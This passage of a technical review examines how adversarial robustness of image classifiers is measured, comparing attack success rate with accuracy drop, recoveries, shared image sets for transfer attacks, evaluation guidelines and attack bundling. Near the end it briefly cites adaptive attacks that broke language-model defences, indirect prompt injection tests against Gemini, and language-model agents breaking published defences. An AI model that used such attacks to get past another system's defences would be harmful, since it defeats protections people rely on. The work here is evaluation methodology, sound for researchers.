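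The check doesn't cover errors from using a different clean set. It presumably used the true originals, since otherwise recoveries would not account for the whole gap. This limitation matters little for ImageNet-C, because Hendrycks and Dietterich made it from ImageNet's own validation photographs (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). Each degraded image has a clean original, so it should have been possible to match the pairs and count flips directly.

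ImageNet-R is a harder case because its images, such as a painting of a fox, have no original photograph whose classification could change. Its "ASR" instead compares accuracy on two sets of unrelated pictures. If one set is harder for reasons other than artistic style, the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Where recoveries come from

A misclassified image is often a tiny change away from the right answer. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) showed this in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* by searching, within RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budget, for changes that would make a model classify images correctly. These changes raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.4% to 100%, and that of a classifier for Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, from 64% to 100%. Noise or a mask will also sometimes correct a misclassified image, but far less often, because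 it isn't aimed at the right answer.

Ordinary image changes can even raise overall accuracy. Some systems average a model's predictions over several versions of an image, such as different crops. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) found that this improved accuracy for every architecture tested, although it also made a sizeable number of correct predictions wrong.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, counted flips and recoveries separately for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, including blur, rotation and fog, most at three severities. The nine models in their main comparison always give the same output for the same input, so randomness did not cause the recoveries. The table gives averages as shares of all questions.

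| Test | Severity | Flips | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Low | 1.79% | 1.05% |
| MMBench | Medium | 3.37% | 1.49% |
| MMBench | High | 6.33% | 1.78% |
| MMMU-Pro | Low | 2.16% | 1.74% |
| MMMU-Pro | Medium | 3.20% | 2.31% |
| MMMU-Pro | High | 4.47% | 2.82% |

Recoveries rise with severity, but flips rise faster, so the accuracy drop hides a larger share of the flips when the changes are mild. On MMBench, recoveries cancel 59% of the flips at low severity and 28% at high severity. Recoveries are more common on MMMU-Pro, where the models initially get only 31% to 42% of questions right and so have many more wrong answers to recover. For Qwen3-VL-4B, recoveries on MMMU-Pro outnumber flips, 2.8% to 2.4%. Altering the pictures improved its accuracy slightly on average, even though its ASR was about 7.5%.

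The gap between ASR and relative accuracy drop also depends on the number of possible answers. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, asked a model 192 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and it got 152 right. When they left the picture unchanged but replaced the model's internal representation of it with random values of the same mean and spread, 80 answers changed and accuracy fell by 25 points, or 48 questions. On a yes/no question every changed answer is either a flip or a recovery, so there must have been 64 flips and 16 recoveries. The ASR is therefore 42.1%, while the relative drop is 31.6%. The model recovered 40% of its wrong answers, which is unsurprising if it was close to guessing. A guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is very rarely right, so recoveries there probably come mostly from images where the right class was already a close second.

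Recoveries almost never occur when an attack pushes each image away from its true label. Tao and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack of this kind on the Tiny-ImageNet classifier, and it left only 0.02% of the images correctly classified, so recoveries can't have exceeded that share. An attack that pushes images away from the model's current answer can produce many recoveries, as *MiniFool* found with digits.

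Some tests, including RobustBench, rule out recoveries by design. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and removed initially misclassified images before measuring attack success.

### When model rankings survive the estimate

Zimmerli and colleagues say that their estimate still ranks models consistently, but they give no rank correlation. If the estimate were too low by the same amount for every model, the order would not change at all. But the size of the error depends on clean accuracy. For a model with clean accuracy $C$ that recovers a share $r$ of its initially misclassified images, it is

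$$\frac{r\,(1-C)}{C}$$

With $r$ = 10%, the error is 1.5 points for the most accurate of the 36 models (87.2%) and 9.1 points for the least accurate (52.3%), so the estimate makes inaccurate models look more robust than they are. A recovery rate of 10% is realistic, since applying it to all 36 models gives an average error of 3.1 points. Differences in clean accuracy alone then produce a standard deviation of 1.7 points, close to the reported 1.93. This suggests, but does not establish, that much of the reported variation is between models, which can change their ranking.

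The table applies the same 10% to two pairs of models on ImageNet-C.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Estimated ASR | ASR with 10% recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 74.1% | **16.7%** | 20.2% |
| BEiTv2-B (ImageNet-21K) | 86.2% | 16.8% | **18.4%** |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 59.6% | **35.6%** | 42.4% |
| ResNet50 | 80.0% | 39.3% | **41.8%** |

Both pairs change order, but only about a dozen of the 630 possible pairs do so under this assumption, so Zimmerli and colleagues are probably right about the broad ranking. No plausible correction would put ViT-MAE, at 56.9% on ImageNet-C, ahead of DINOv2-G, at 9.6%. The ranking is unreliable where two models have similar estimates but very different clean accuracies. Seventeen of the 36 models have estimates between 16.4% and 25.1%, so small errors could move a model several places.

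Models may also recover different shares of their wrong answers, which would cause more reversals. The figures from Saxena and colleagues imply that recovery rates on MMBench range from about 7% for Molmo2-8B to about 18% for Qwen3-VL-30B.

ImageNet-R is a larger problem for the overall ranking, because it is the only category in which nobody can observe a flip. Swinv2-L has a lower average ASR than SigLIP2-SO400 over the other five categories, 14.2% against 17.9%. Adding ImageNet-R reverses the order, with 16.8% for Swinv2-L and 15.6% for SigLIP2-SO400.

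### The same accuracy with different answers

Recoveries can fully offset flips, leaving accuracy unchanged. If a model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and a change to the images causes 100 flips and 100 recoveries, the model still classifies 600 correctly.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 500 | 100 |
| **Wrong before** | 100 | 300 |

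Accuracy is 60% before and after the attack, so the accuracy drop is zero. But a tenth of all predictions have flipped from correct to incorrect, so the ASR is 100/600, or 16.7%.

Something similar happened in *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models that find the right button or text field in a screenshot of a web page. One test changed the style of the page, and another zoomed out to 70%. Each test compared 4,680 pairs of results, from the same 390 tasks under 12 combinations of model and instructions. The ASRs in the table are calculated from the models' average clean accuracy of 69.4%.

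| Change | Flips | Recoveries | Accuracy drop | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points | 11.6% |
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points | 14.9% |

Zooming out is more than four times as harmful as changing the style when measured by accuracy drop, but only about 1.3 times as harmful when measured by ASR. Wang and colleagues compared flips with recoveries using McNemar's test, which ignores results that stay the same and checks whether the other two counts differ by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant in 9 of the 12 combinations for zoom and in only one for style. A non-significant result here means that flips and recoveries roughly balance, which can happen even when many of the model's answers change.

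The accuracies before and after an attack can be consistent with a wide range of ASRs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) makes the same point about replacing one model with another: classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on 1% to 19% of samples. If an attack lowers accuracy from 91% to 90%, between 1% and 10% of all samples could have changed from correct to incorrect, which gives an ASR between 1.1% and 11%.

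The two accuracies and the share of changed answers determine the number of flips only on yes/no questions, as in the *TIVS* example. On other questions they are not always enough, as in the GoogLeNet example in the first section.

### Choosing between the measures

ASR measures how often an attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. It is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose which images to alter, because the attacker will leave the misclassified ones alone. Somebody using a mask to get a banned picture past a content filter has no reason to alter a picture that the filter already misses. Correcting the filter's mistakes on other pictures doesn't make up for the ones that get through.

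Accuracy drop measures the user's net loss of correct answers. It suits changes that affect every image, such as fog or a new camera, because a wrong answer that the change corrects is then as useful as any other correct answer.

People who update models have a similar choice. A new version may be more accurate overall and still fail on inputs that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts these failures separately, as "negative flips", although it divides their number by the total number of samples rather than by the number the old model got right.

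Zimmerli and colleagues treat all six categories as attacks, so ASR is a consistent choice. But for much of ImageNet-C, which includes weather and ordinary image noise, the overall loss of accuracy is arguably more useful. For that purpose, the recoveries missing from their ASR estimate are not an error.

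## Transfer attacks on ImageNet: testing only images every model gets right

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters images to fool one model, the source, then uses them against other models, the targets, without needing access to those models. Many studies of transfer attacks use only images that every model in the study initially classifies correctly. This rule is stricter than the one for the usual attack success rate (ASR), which excludes only the images that the model under test misclassifies and so scores each model on a different set of images.

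### Where the rule comes from

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly, because success rates are "less meaningful" if the models already misclassify the original image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had given the same reason, in nearly the same words, for using 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 5,000 such images in each ImageNet experiment.

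Excluding initially misclassified images matters more for transfer attacks than for direct ones, because transfer attacks often fail and ordinary errors can then make up most of the measured success rate. Dong and colleagues added momentum to an existing attack, so that each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. Against their best-defended target, this raised the success rate of attacks built on the network Inception v3 from 4.1% to 7.8%. If the target had also misclassified 20% of the images without any attack, and these errors had counted as successes, the rates would have been 23.3% and 26.2%, making the near doubling look like a minor improvement.

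On a shared set, every model has 100% clean accuracy, so there are no initially misclassified samples and no recoveries. ASR, the all-sample success rate, error under attack and both versions of the accuracy drop are therefore equal. The shared set also removes the differences in clean accuracy that change the models' ranking on RobustBench.

Some studies apply a looser rule. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) requires only that the source models classify the images correctly, so images that the target model already misclassified can count as successful attacks.

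Researchers must also decide whether to count altered images that failed to fool the source model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* counts them. If an attack fools the source model on 600 of 1,000 images, and 300 of those 600 also fool the target model, the transfer rate is 30% of all the images but 50% of those that fooled the source.

### Fragile images and hard images

Images in a shared set can still differ in how easy they are to attack. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the choice of images matters. Their seven models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to two vision transformers, then a recent design. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images included 19,025 (about 38%) that all seven models classified correctly.

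They attacked each of these images from each model and tried the results on the other six, which gives 42 source-target pairs. They used three attacks:

- PGD, which changes the image in many small steps within a fixed budget
- CW, which looks for a small change that is enough to cause an error
- MI-FGSM, the momentum attack from Dong and colleagues

The attacks could change each colour value by up to 38 steps out of 255, far more than the 4 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. The reported counts imply average transfer success rates of 22% for PGD, 14% for CW and 67% for MI-FGSM.

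Ozbulak and colleagues also tried changes that were not aimed at any model: two kinds of random noise, and a uniform shift in pixel values that they call a change in contrast. These altered the prediction of at least one model on 9,615 images, just over half. This criterion is easy to meet, since only one of the seven models has to change its prediction and each image gets many tries. Even so, attacks transferred far more often from these images than from the other 9,410.

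They then looked for a way to find fragile images with less computation, using only a model's predictions on the original images. They divided the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely one. A ratio near 1 means that the model gave the right class only slightly more probability than the runner-up. The table gives average transfer success for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios, which they call hard, and the tenth with the highest, which they call fragile. The "hard" images are hard to attack but easy for the models to classify.

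| Source and target | Attack | Hard tenth | All images | Fragile tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | PGD | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | PGD | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | PGD | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | PGD | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | MI-FGSM | 51.7% | 68.6% | 83.5% |

MI-FGSM beats PGD in every column for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. But PGD's success rate on fragile images (73.2%) is higher than MI-FGSM's on hard ones (51.7%), so a careless choice of images could reverse the order of the two attacks.

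The *MiniFool* digits did not settle whether images that a model barely gets right are easier to attack. In this study they clearly are, although the ratio only moderately predicts how easy any single image is to attack. Its correlation with the number of successful transfers is 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for MI-FGSM.

Some of the flips are between very similar classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that in 71% of the PGD and CW examples that transferred, the wrong answer was already among the five most likely classes for the original image. Of the successful examples made from pictures of dogs and related animals, 85% were classified as another class in the same group. Those pictures also produced about 21 successful transfers each, compared with 15 for the average image. An ASR computed on ImageNet may therefore partly measure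 how easily models confuse one breed with another.

### How much a random draw can matter

Few researchers would deliberately choose only fragile images, so Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much results vary by chance. They drew 1,000 images, the most common sample size in such studies, at random from the 19,025 and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws, which matches their range for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L (38.7% to 51.2%). However, their tables show a range of 13.6 points for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet.

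The 12.5 points are easy to misread, because they separate the two most extreme draws out of 10,000. The average success rate from ViT-B to ViT-L was 44.7%, so the standard deviation of a random draw of 1,000 images is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.447 \times 0.553}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest results from 10,000 draws should be about 12 points apart, close to what they found. Two research groups that each draw 1,000 images would usually get results within 4 or 5 points of each other. A 2-point gap between attacks tested on different draws could therefore easily be due to chance, but a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be.

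Ozbulak and colleagues propose leaving out the images with the lowest and highest ratios. When they dropped the quarter at each end, the ViT-B to ViT-L range shrank from 12.5 to 7.6 points. The filter itself probably did not cause this. An attack either succeeds or fails on each image, so the spread across random draws depends mainly on the number of images and the average success rate. The average fell only from 44.7% to 42.0%, so the range should have stayed above 11 points.

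Larger samples are a more reliable remedy. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. Reusing the same images also helps, because two attacks are then tested on the same mix of easy and hard images. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) reused 1,000 images from an earlier paper, so it could also take most of its comparison results from there.

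### When two models get different images right

The extra images that a more accurate model gets right can raise its ASR, as the comparison of models A and B showed. Suppose a strong model is right on 900 of 1,000 images, a weak one is right on 650, and both are right on 600.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared images | 600 | 600 |
| Flips on shared images | 120 (20%) | 180 (30%) |
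| Other images right before the attack | 300 | 50 |
| Flips on other images | 180 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| All flips | 300 of 900 | 220 of 650 |
| Attack success rate | 33.3% | 33.8% |

The two models are almost equally robust by ASR, but on the 600 images both classify correctly, the attack flips 1.5 times as many of the weak model's answers as the strong model's. Each model's ASR is a weighted average of its flip rates on these shared images and on the images only it classifies correctly. The shared images make up 67% of the strong model's correct answers and 92% of the weak model's.

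If the attack flipped 186 of the strong model's 300 other images instead of 180, the strong model's ASR would rise to 34.0%, above the weak model's. This would be an example of Simpson's paradox, because the strong model would still have the lower flip rate in both groups, 20% against 30% and 62% against 80%.

The shared images are better for comparing how well models resist the attack on the same pictures, but they are not needed to compare two attacks on a single model.

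### What a shared set leaves out

In the example, 180 of the strong model's 300 flips are on images outside the shared set. Its shared-set ASR is 20%, but an attacker can flip a third of all its correct answers. Anyone who wants to know how the strong model will perform in use needs the second figure. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the analysis on their own filtered set best-case, because the filtering removes images that are hard for at least one model.

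The shared set can't contain more images than the least accurate model gets right, and each new model can only shrink it. If seven models were each 80% accurate and made their errors independently, only 21% of the images would remain ($0.8^7$). Real models often fail on the same images, which is presumably why Ozbulak and colleagues still had 38% left even though their study included older networks such as AlexNet.

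Adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose a third model gets only 400 of the 600 shared images right, so the other 200 are dropped. If those 200 include 60 of the strong model's 120 flips and 130 of the weak model's 180, the success rates on the remaining 400 are 15% for the strong model and 12.5% for the weak one. The weak model now looks more robust, although neither model nor the attack has changed.

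The filter also changes the mix of subjects in the test set. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. The class counts from Ozbulak and colleagues imply that 66% of the bird images (1,937 of 2,950) passed the filter, but only 26% of the snake images (223 of 850). Dong and colleagues limited this effect by taking images from all 1,000 classes, but within each class they still used only images that all seven models classified correctly.

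Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tried to make a shared set of images that would stay usable with later models. They chose 5,000 images that all their target models got right and published the file names. They reported accuracy under attack instead of ASR so that other researchers could add models without choosing new images.

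For the original models, accuracy under attack is 100% minus ASR. A model added later may misclassify some of the images even before an attack, so a fair comparison also requires its clean accuracy on the same images.

### Selection rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent transfer studies use different rules for which images to count. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) follows the older practice and tests 1,000 images that all its models classify correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) takes one random image from each class. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses images from a 2017 competition and divides the number of successes by the total number of adversarial examples it created.

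*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) attacks all 5,000 images in RobustBench's ImageNet subset and reports average clean accuracy separately. This is sensible for a study with 85 ImageNet targets, because the set of images that every target classifies correctly could be very small and would depend heavily on the least accurate targets.

The most extensive recent benchmark counts ordinary errors as successes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred attacks because they thought many earlier comparisons were unfair. They use a fixed set of 1,000 images and don't say that the targets must classify them correctly before the attack. Their "attack success rate" is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies, which is the target's error rate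 under attack.

The effect probably shows in the results for an adversarially trained target. The gradient-based attacks score from 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16, an ordinary network, but only 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained model. I-FGSM, a basic iterative attack, scores 39.7% on this defended model and 7.5% on an undefended vision transformer, which, taken at face value, would mean the defended model is about five times easier to fool.

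A more likely explanation is that the defended model already gets well over a third of the images wrong. All but one of the targeted attacks score 0.3% or less on the same model, which provides some support for this because an ordinary error rarely produces the label the attacker chose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since targeted attacks transfer poorly in general.

Wang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the defended model, but one untargeted attack leaves it wrong on 38.4% of the images. Unless that attack caused recoveries, the clean error can't be higher than that. If it is 38%, the actual ASRs are much lower than the published figures:

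| Attack on the defended model | Published rate | ASR if clean error is 38% |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 4.2% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 15.5% |

MEF, the best gradient-based attack on average, would then flip nearly four times as many correct answers as MI-FGSM, although it looks only slightly better in the published rates. The order of the attacks would not change, assuming no attack corrects an initially misclassified image, but comparisons between targets are less reliable because each target has its own clean error. Publishing each target's clean accuracy on the 1,000 images would be enough to correct for this.

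## The 2018 and 2019 evaluation guidelines: attack strength and perturbation size

A low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak, because the measured rate is only a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve within the same perturbation budget. In 2018 and 2019, after stronger attacks had defeated many published defences, several researchers wrote guidelines for tightening this bound and for reporting how much an attack needs to change the input.

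### Defences that only looked robust

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested five defences. For each, they first reproduced the kind of attack used in the original paper, then tried to find a stronger one.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy, original kind of attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PixelDefend (moves images closer to typical training images) | 75% | under 10% |
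| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 47% | 47% |
| ImageNet | JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| ImageNet | Denoising network | 75% | 0% |

The denoising network cleans each image before it reaches the classifier. Its designers had tested the defended system with transfer attacks, which they built on the classifier alone. But the denoiser and the classifier together form one larger network, so Uesato and colleagues attacked that network directly, and accuracy fell to zero. The defence had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers didn't know how it worked. The 75% may be a fair estimate for that kind of attacker, but we can learn little from it about an attacker who knows the defence.

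PixelDefend was harder to attack because its many processing steps leave almost no usable gradient. Uesato and colleagues used an attack called SPSA, which makes small random changes to the image and uses the resulting changes in the model's output to estimate which direction to move the image in.

Adversarial training remained effective against SPSA, which left 51% of answers correct, slightly more than the 47% left by the gradient attack. SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where the gradient attack had failed. When two very different attacks fail on nearly the same images, the bound is probably tight, although this doesn't prove it.

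The choice of images also affected one of the comparisons. The original paper on random resizing tested only images that every model in a fixed group classified correctly, similar to the shared sets in transfer studies. Uesato and colleagues picked 1,000 images at random, so their 36% includes ordinary errors, which partly explains why it differs from the original figure.

### Checking why an attack failed

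Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated the search for weak evaluations. Their software looks for six signs that a gradient-based attack failed for technical reasons:

- The model's gradients are zero, or the software can't compute them.
- The model's loss jumps around near the input, for example because the defence adds randomness.
- The attack found an adversarial example but went on searching and returned a later, unsuccessful image.
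- The attack was still making progress when it stopped.
- The attack fooled a stand-in model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The third problem is that the software records some successful attacks as failures, which makes the measured ASR too low. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in the four most widely used attack libraries. It affected 23% of the samples in the original test of one defence.

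They then repaired the attacks on seven defences whose original evaluations were unreliable. Robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for one defence, from 77% to 1% for another and from 67% to 9% for a third. Each figure comes from only 100 samples and could be several points off, but sampling error can't explain falls of this size. The software raised no warning for an adversarially trained model that still got 48% of its answers right.

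A result without warnings doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a different attack may still work, and a warning doesn't show how much the measured robustness would fall under a better attack. Pintor and colleagues also tested five models from RobustBench. On each model, an attack with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to five of ten samples. The attack could clearly be improved, but this result doesn't show how many more samples a better one would flip within the perturbation limit.

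### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

These problems have continued. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. It cites one re-evaluation that broke all thirteen defences it examined, dating from 2018 to 2020. The paper lists adversarial training among the few approaches that have survived attacks designed specifically to break them.

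A recent example is purification with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. The defence adds random noise to an image, then uses the generator to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the estimates for one such defence, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. A later study used complete gradients and estimated about 46.84%, and another found 16.8% after controlling the randomness. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the defence normally draws new random noise for every image. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to check the attack. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault.

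Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the high robustness estimates to errors in the software that computed the gradients and to tests that ran the random purification only once per altered image. When they corrected both, robustness fell below 17.19%. Their stricter test counts an attack as successful if any of several runs, typically ten, gives a wrong answer. This changes the measure as well as the attack. A model that classifies an unaltered image correctly on 90% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten independent runs, so clean accuracy should be measured by the same rule.

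*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, the standard attack suite on RobustBench, overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Attack strength appears to matter much less for some other models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the attack steps from 100 to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but the measured accuracy was only about half a point above the RobustBench figures.

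Weak attacks have misled researchers outside image classification too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve language model defences they tested, although most of the twelve had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defences meant to keep training data private also looked better than they were because researchers tested them with fixed attacks and settings.

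An attack can also look stronger than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines a re-evaluation that had found almost no robustness in a defence combining predictions at several image resolutions. Some perturbations in the re-evaluation were up to 20 times larger than the stated budget. A measured ASR is a lower bound only if every altered input stays within the budget. When the attacks were kept within it, the defence retained a non-trivial part of its robustness. Many of the perturbations that fooled the defence also fooled people, which suggests that the true label of some of those images had changed.

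Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) tested it on two standard purification defences and measured 0.0% robust accuracy for both. But this attack doesn't keep to the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the 0% and DiffPure's original 70.64% were measured under different perturbation budgets. Under Carlini and colleagues' guidelines, an attack breaks a defence's claim only if it stays within the budget the claim covers. An attack outside that budget can still show that the defence has limited practical value.

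Building a custom attack used to require an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, language model agents broke 37% of real published defences. Current agents would probably do better, so researchers have less excuse for testing a new defence only with ready-made attacks.

### Plotting success against the budget

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines recommend reporting clean accuracy, since a defence that makes many errors on unperturbed inputs may not be worth having. They also recommend plotting ASR against the perturbation budget. Researchers still use the guidelines; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, cites them and reports AutoAttack results at several budgets.

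Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide large differences between models. Lorenz and colleagues, who questioned whether RobustBench's budget is realistic, ran AutoAttack on undefended models at five budgets. The table gives the attack's success rates on three datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images, including CelebA-HQ, which contains celebrities' faces.

| Largest change per colour value (of 255) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
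|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 11% | 93% |

At a perturbation size of 8, which RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, all three models look equally vulnerable. At 0.5, the attack success rate on ImageNet is more than eight times that on CelebA-HQ.

Initially misclassified samples affect the attack success rate (ASR) most at small perturbation budgets. Lorenz and colleagues may count these samples as successes. If they do, 9 of the 11 percentage points at the smallest budget are ordinary errors, since the CelebA-HQ model has a clean accuracy of 91%, and the ASR without them is only about 2%. At a budget of 8, counting them makes no difference because the attack flips every prediction.

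The two ends of the curve depend on the measure. These are the values for the first section's model, which has a clean accuracy of 90%, under a perfect attack:

| Measure | Budget of zero | Unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 100% |
| All-sample success rate | 0% | 90% |
| Error under attack | 10% | 100% |

With no limit on perturbation size, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so ASR should reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The all-sample success rate cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a researcher who expects it to reach 100% would wrongly suspect the attack.

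Carlini and colleagues suggest other checks that don't require knowing the correct ASR in advance. ASR should never fall as the perturbation budget grows, and doubling the number of attack steps shouldn't raise it much. An attack with full access to the model should succeed more often than one that uses only its outputs.

The budget check reveals a mistake in Lorenz and colleagues' results for larger ImageNet images. Their appendix lists a success rate of 98.47% at a budget of 2, but 100% at budgets of 1 and 0.5. The table's other columns are consistent only if 98.47% belongs to the smallest budget, so this is probably a misprint rather than a faulty attack.

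For attacks with no limit on perturbation size, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the original and altered inputs. Success rate can't distinguish between these attacks because all of them should reach 100%.

### Combining attacks sample by sample

Different attacks may succeed on different samples. Suppose a model initially classifies 100 samples correctly, and one attack flips the first 50 while another flips the other 50. Each has an ASR of 50%, so a paper that reports only its strongest attack would give 50%. But an attacker who tries both on every sample would flip all 100.

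Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. The bundled rate is at least the best single rate and at most the sum of the single rates. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of $n$ attacks flips a different one of $n$ samples, so the best single rate is $1/n$ while the bundled rate is 100%.

Real attacks usually overlap much more. Carlini and colleagues also recommend taking the worst case for each sample, but they note that the strongest single attack often comes close to that worst case. In the adversarial training test, for example, SPSA added a success on 0.2% of images.

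It can still be hard to know in advance which attack will be strongest. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of an attack that differed only in their loss function. Against one defence, the first version left 99% of samples correctly classified and the second left none. Against another defence, the first left 3% correctly classified and the second left 68%.

Attacks adapted to a particular defence aren't always stronger than fixed ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adapted attacks with their fixed counterparts on Google's language model. The adapted attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other 8, so reporting only the adapted attacks would have made the model look safer in those 8.

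Bundling can also remove recoveries if one of the options is to leave the input unchanged. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports an "ensemble accuracy" that counts a sample as right only if the model classifies the original and all four attacked versions correctly. An initially misclassified sample therefore always counts as wrong, as on RobustBench, even if an attack corrects it.

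Not every attacker can bundle attacks, because, as Goodfellow points out, bundling requires trying several before committing to one. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private, but one who has little time, or whose account the service will block after a few failures, may get only one attempt. In that case, the success rate of a single attack chosen in advance is more realistic.

### Averages that leave out failures

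Researchers also compare attacks by the average size of the change to the input or the average number of queries to the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticises comparisons that use different models, unverified software and unequal computing budgets, and introduces a benchmark that tests attacks under the same conditions. Even under equal conditions, an average taken only over successful attempts can favour the weaker attack.

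Suppose attack P flips 50 easy samples out of 100, each at a distance of 1, and fails on the rest. Attack Q flips the same 50 at a distance of 1 and the 50 harder ones at a distance of 3.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance over successes | 1 | 2 |
| ASR at a budget of 1 | 50% | 50% |
| ASR at a budget of 3 | 50% | 100% |

Q flips every sample that P flips and some harder ones too, so its mean distance is twice as large even though it is the stronger attack. Comparing the attacks only on the 50 samples that both flip is fair and gives each a mean of 1, but it leaves out Q's extra successes. The success rates at each budget show both that Q matches P on the shared samples and that it flips more samples overall.

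The same thing happens with queries. Suppose both attacks may use up to 1,000 queries per sample and need 100 for each easy one. Q needs 300 for each hard one, while P uses all 1,000 on each and fails. The mean over successes is 100 queries for P and 200 for Q. But when failed attempts are included, P used 55,000 queries for 50 successes, or 1,100 per success, while Q used 20,000 for 100, or 200 per success.

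A median distance can include failed attacks by treating their distances as larger than those of all successful attacks, as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail. Including failures in a mean would require assigning each one an arbitrary distance.

The median distance also depends on how researchers treat initially misclassified samples. If they count these samples at a distance of zero, as under the minimum-distance definition, the median is the budget at which error under attack reaches 50%. If they exclude them, as in ASR, the median is the budget at which ASR reaches 50%.

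For a model with 70% clean accuracy, 30% of the distances are zero. Error under attack reaches 50% once the attacker flips 20% of all samples, which is 29% of the initially correct ones. The median distance over all samples is therefore the 29th percentile of the distances for initially correct samples.

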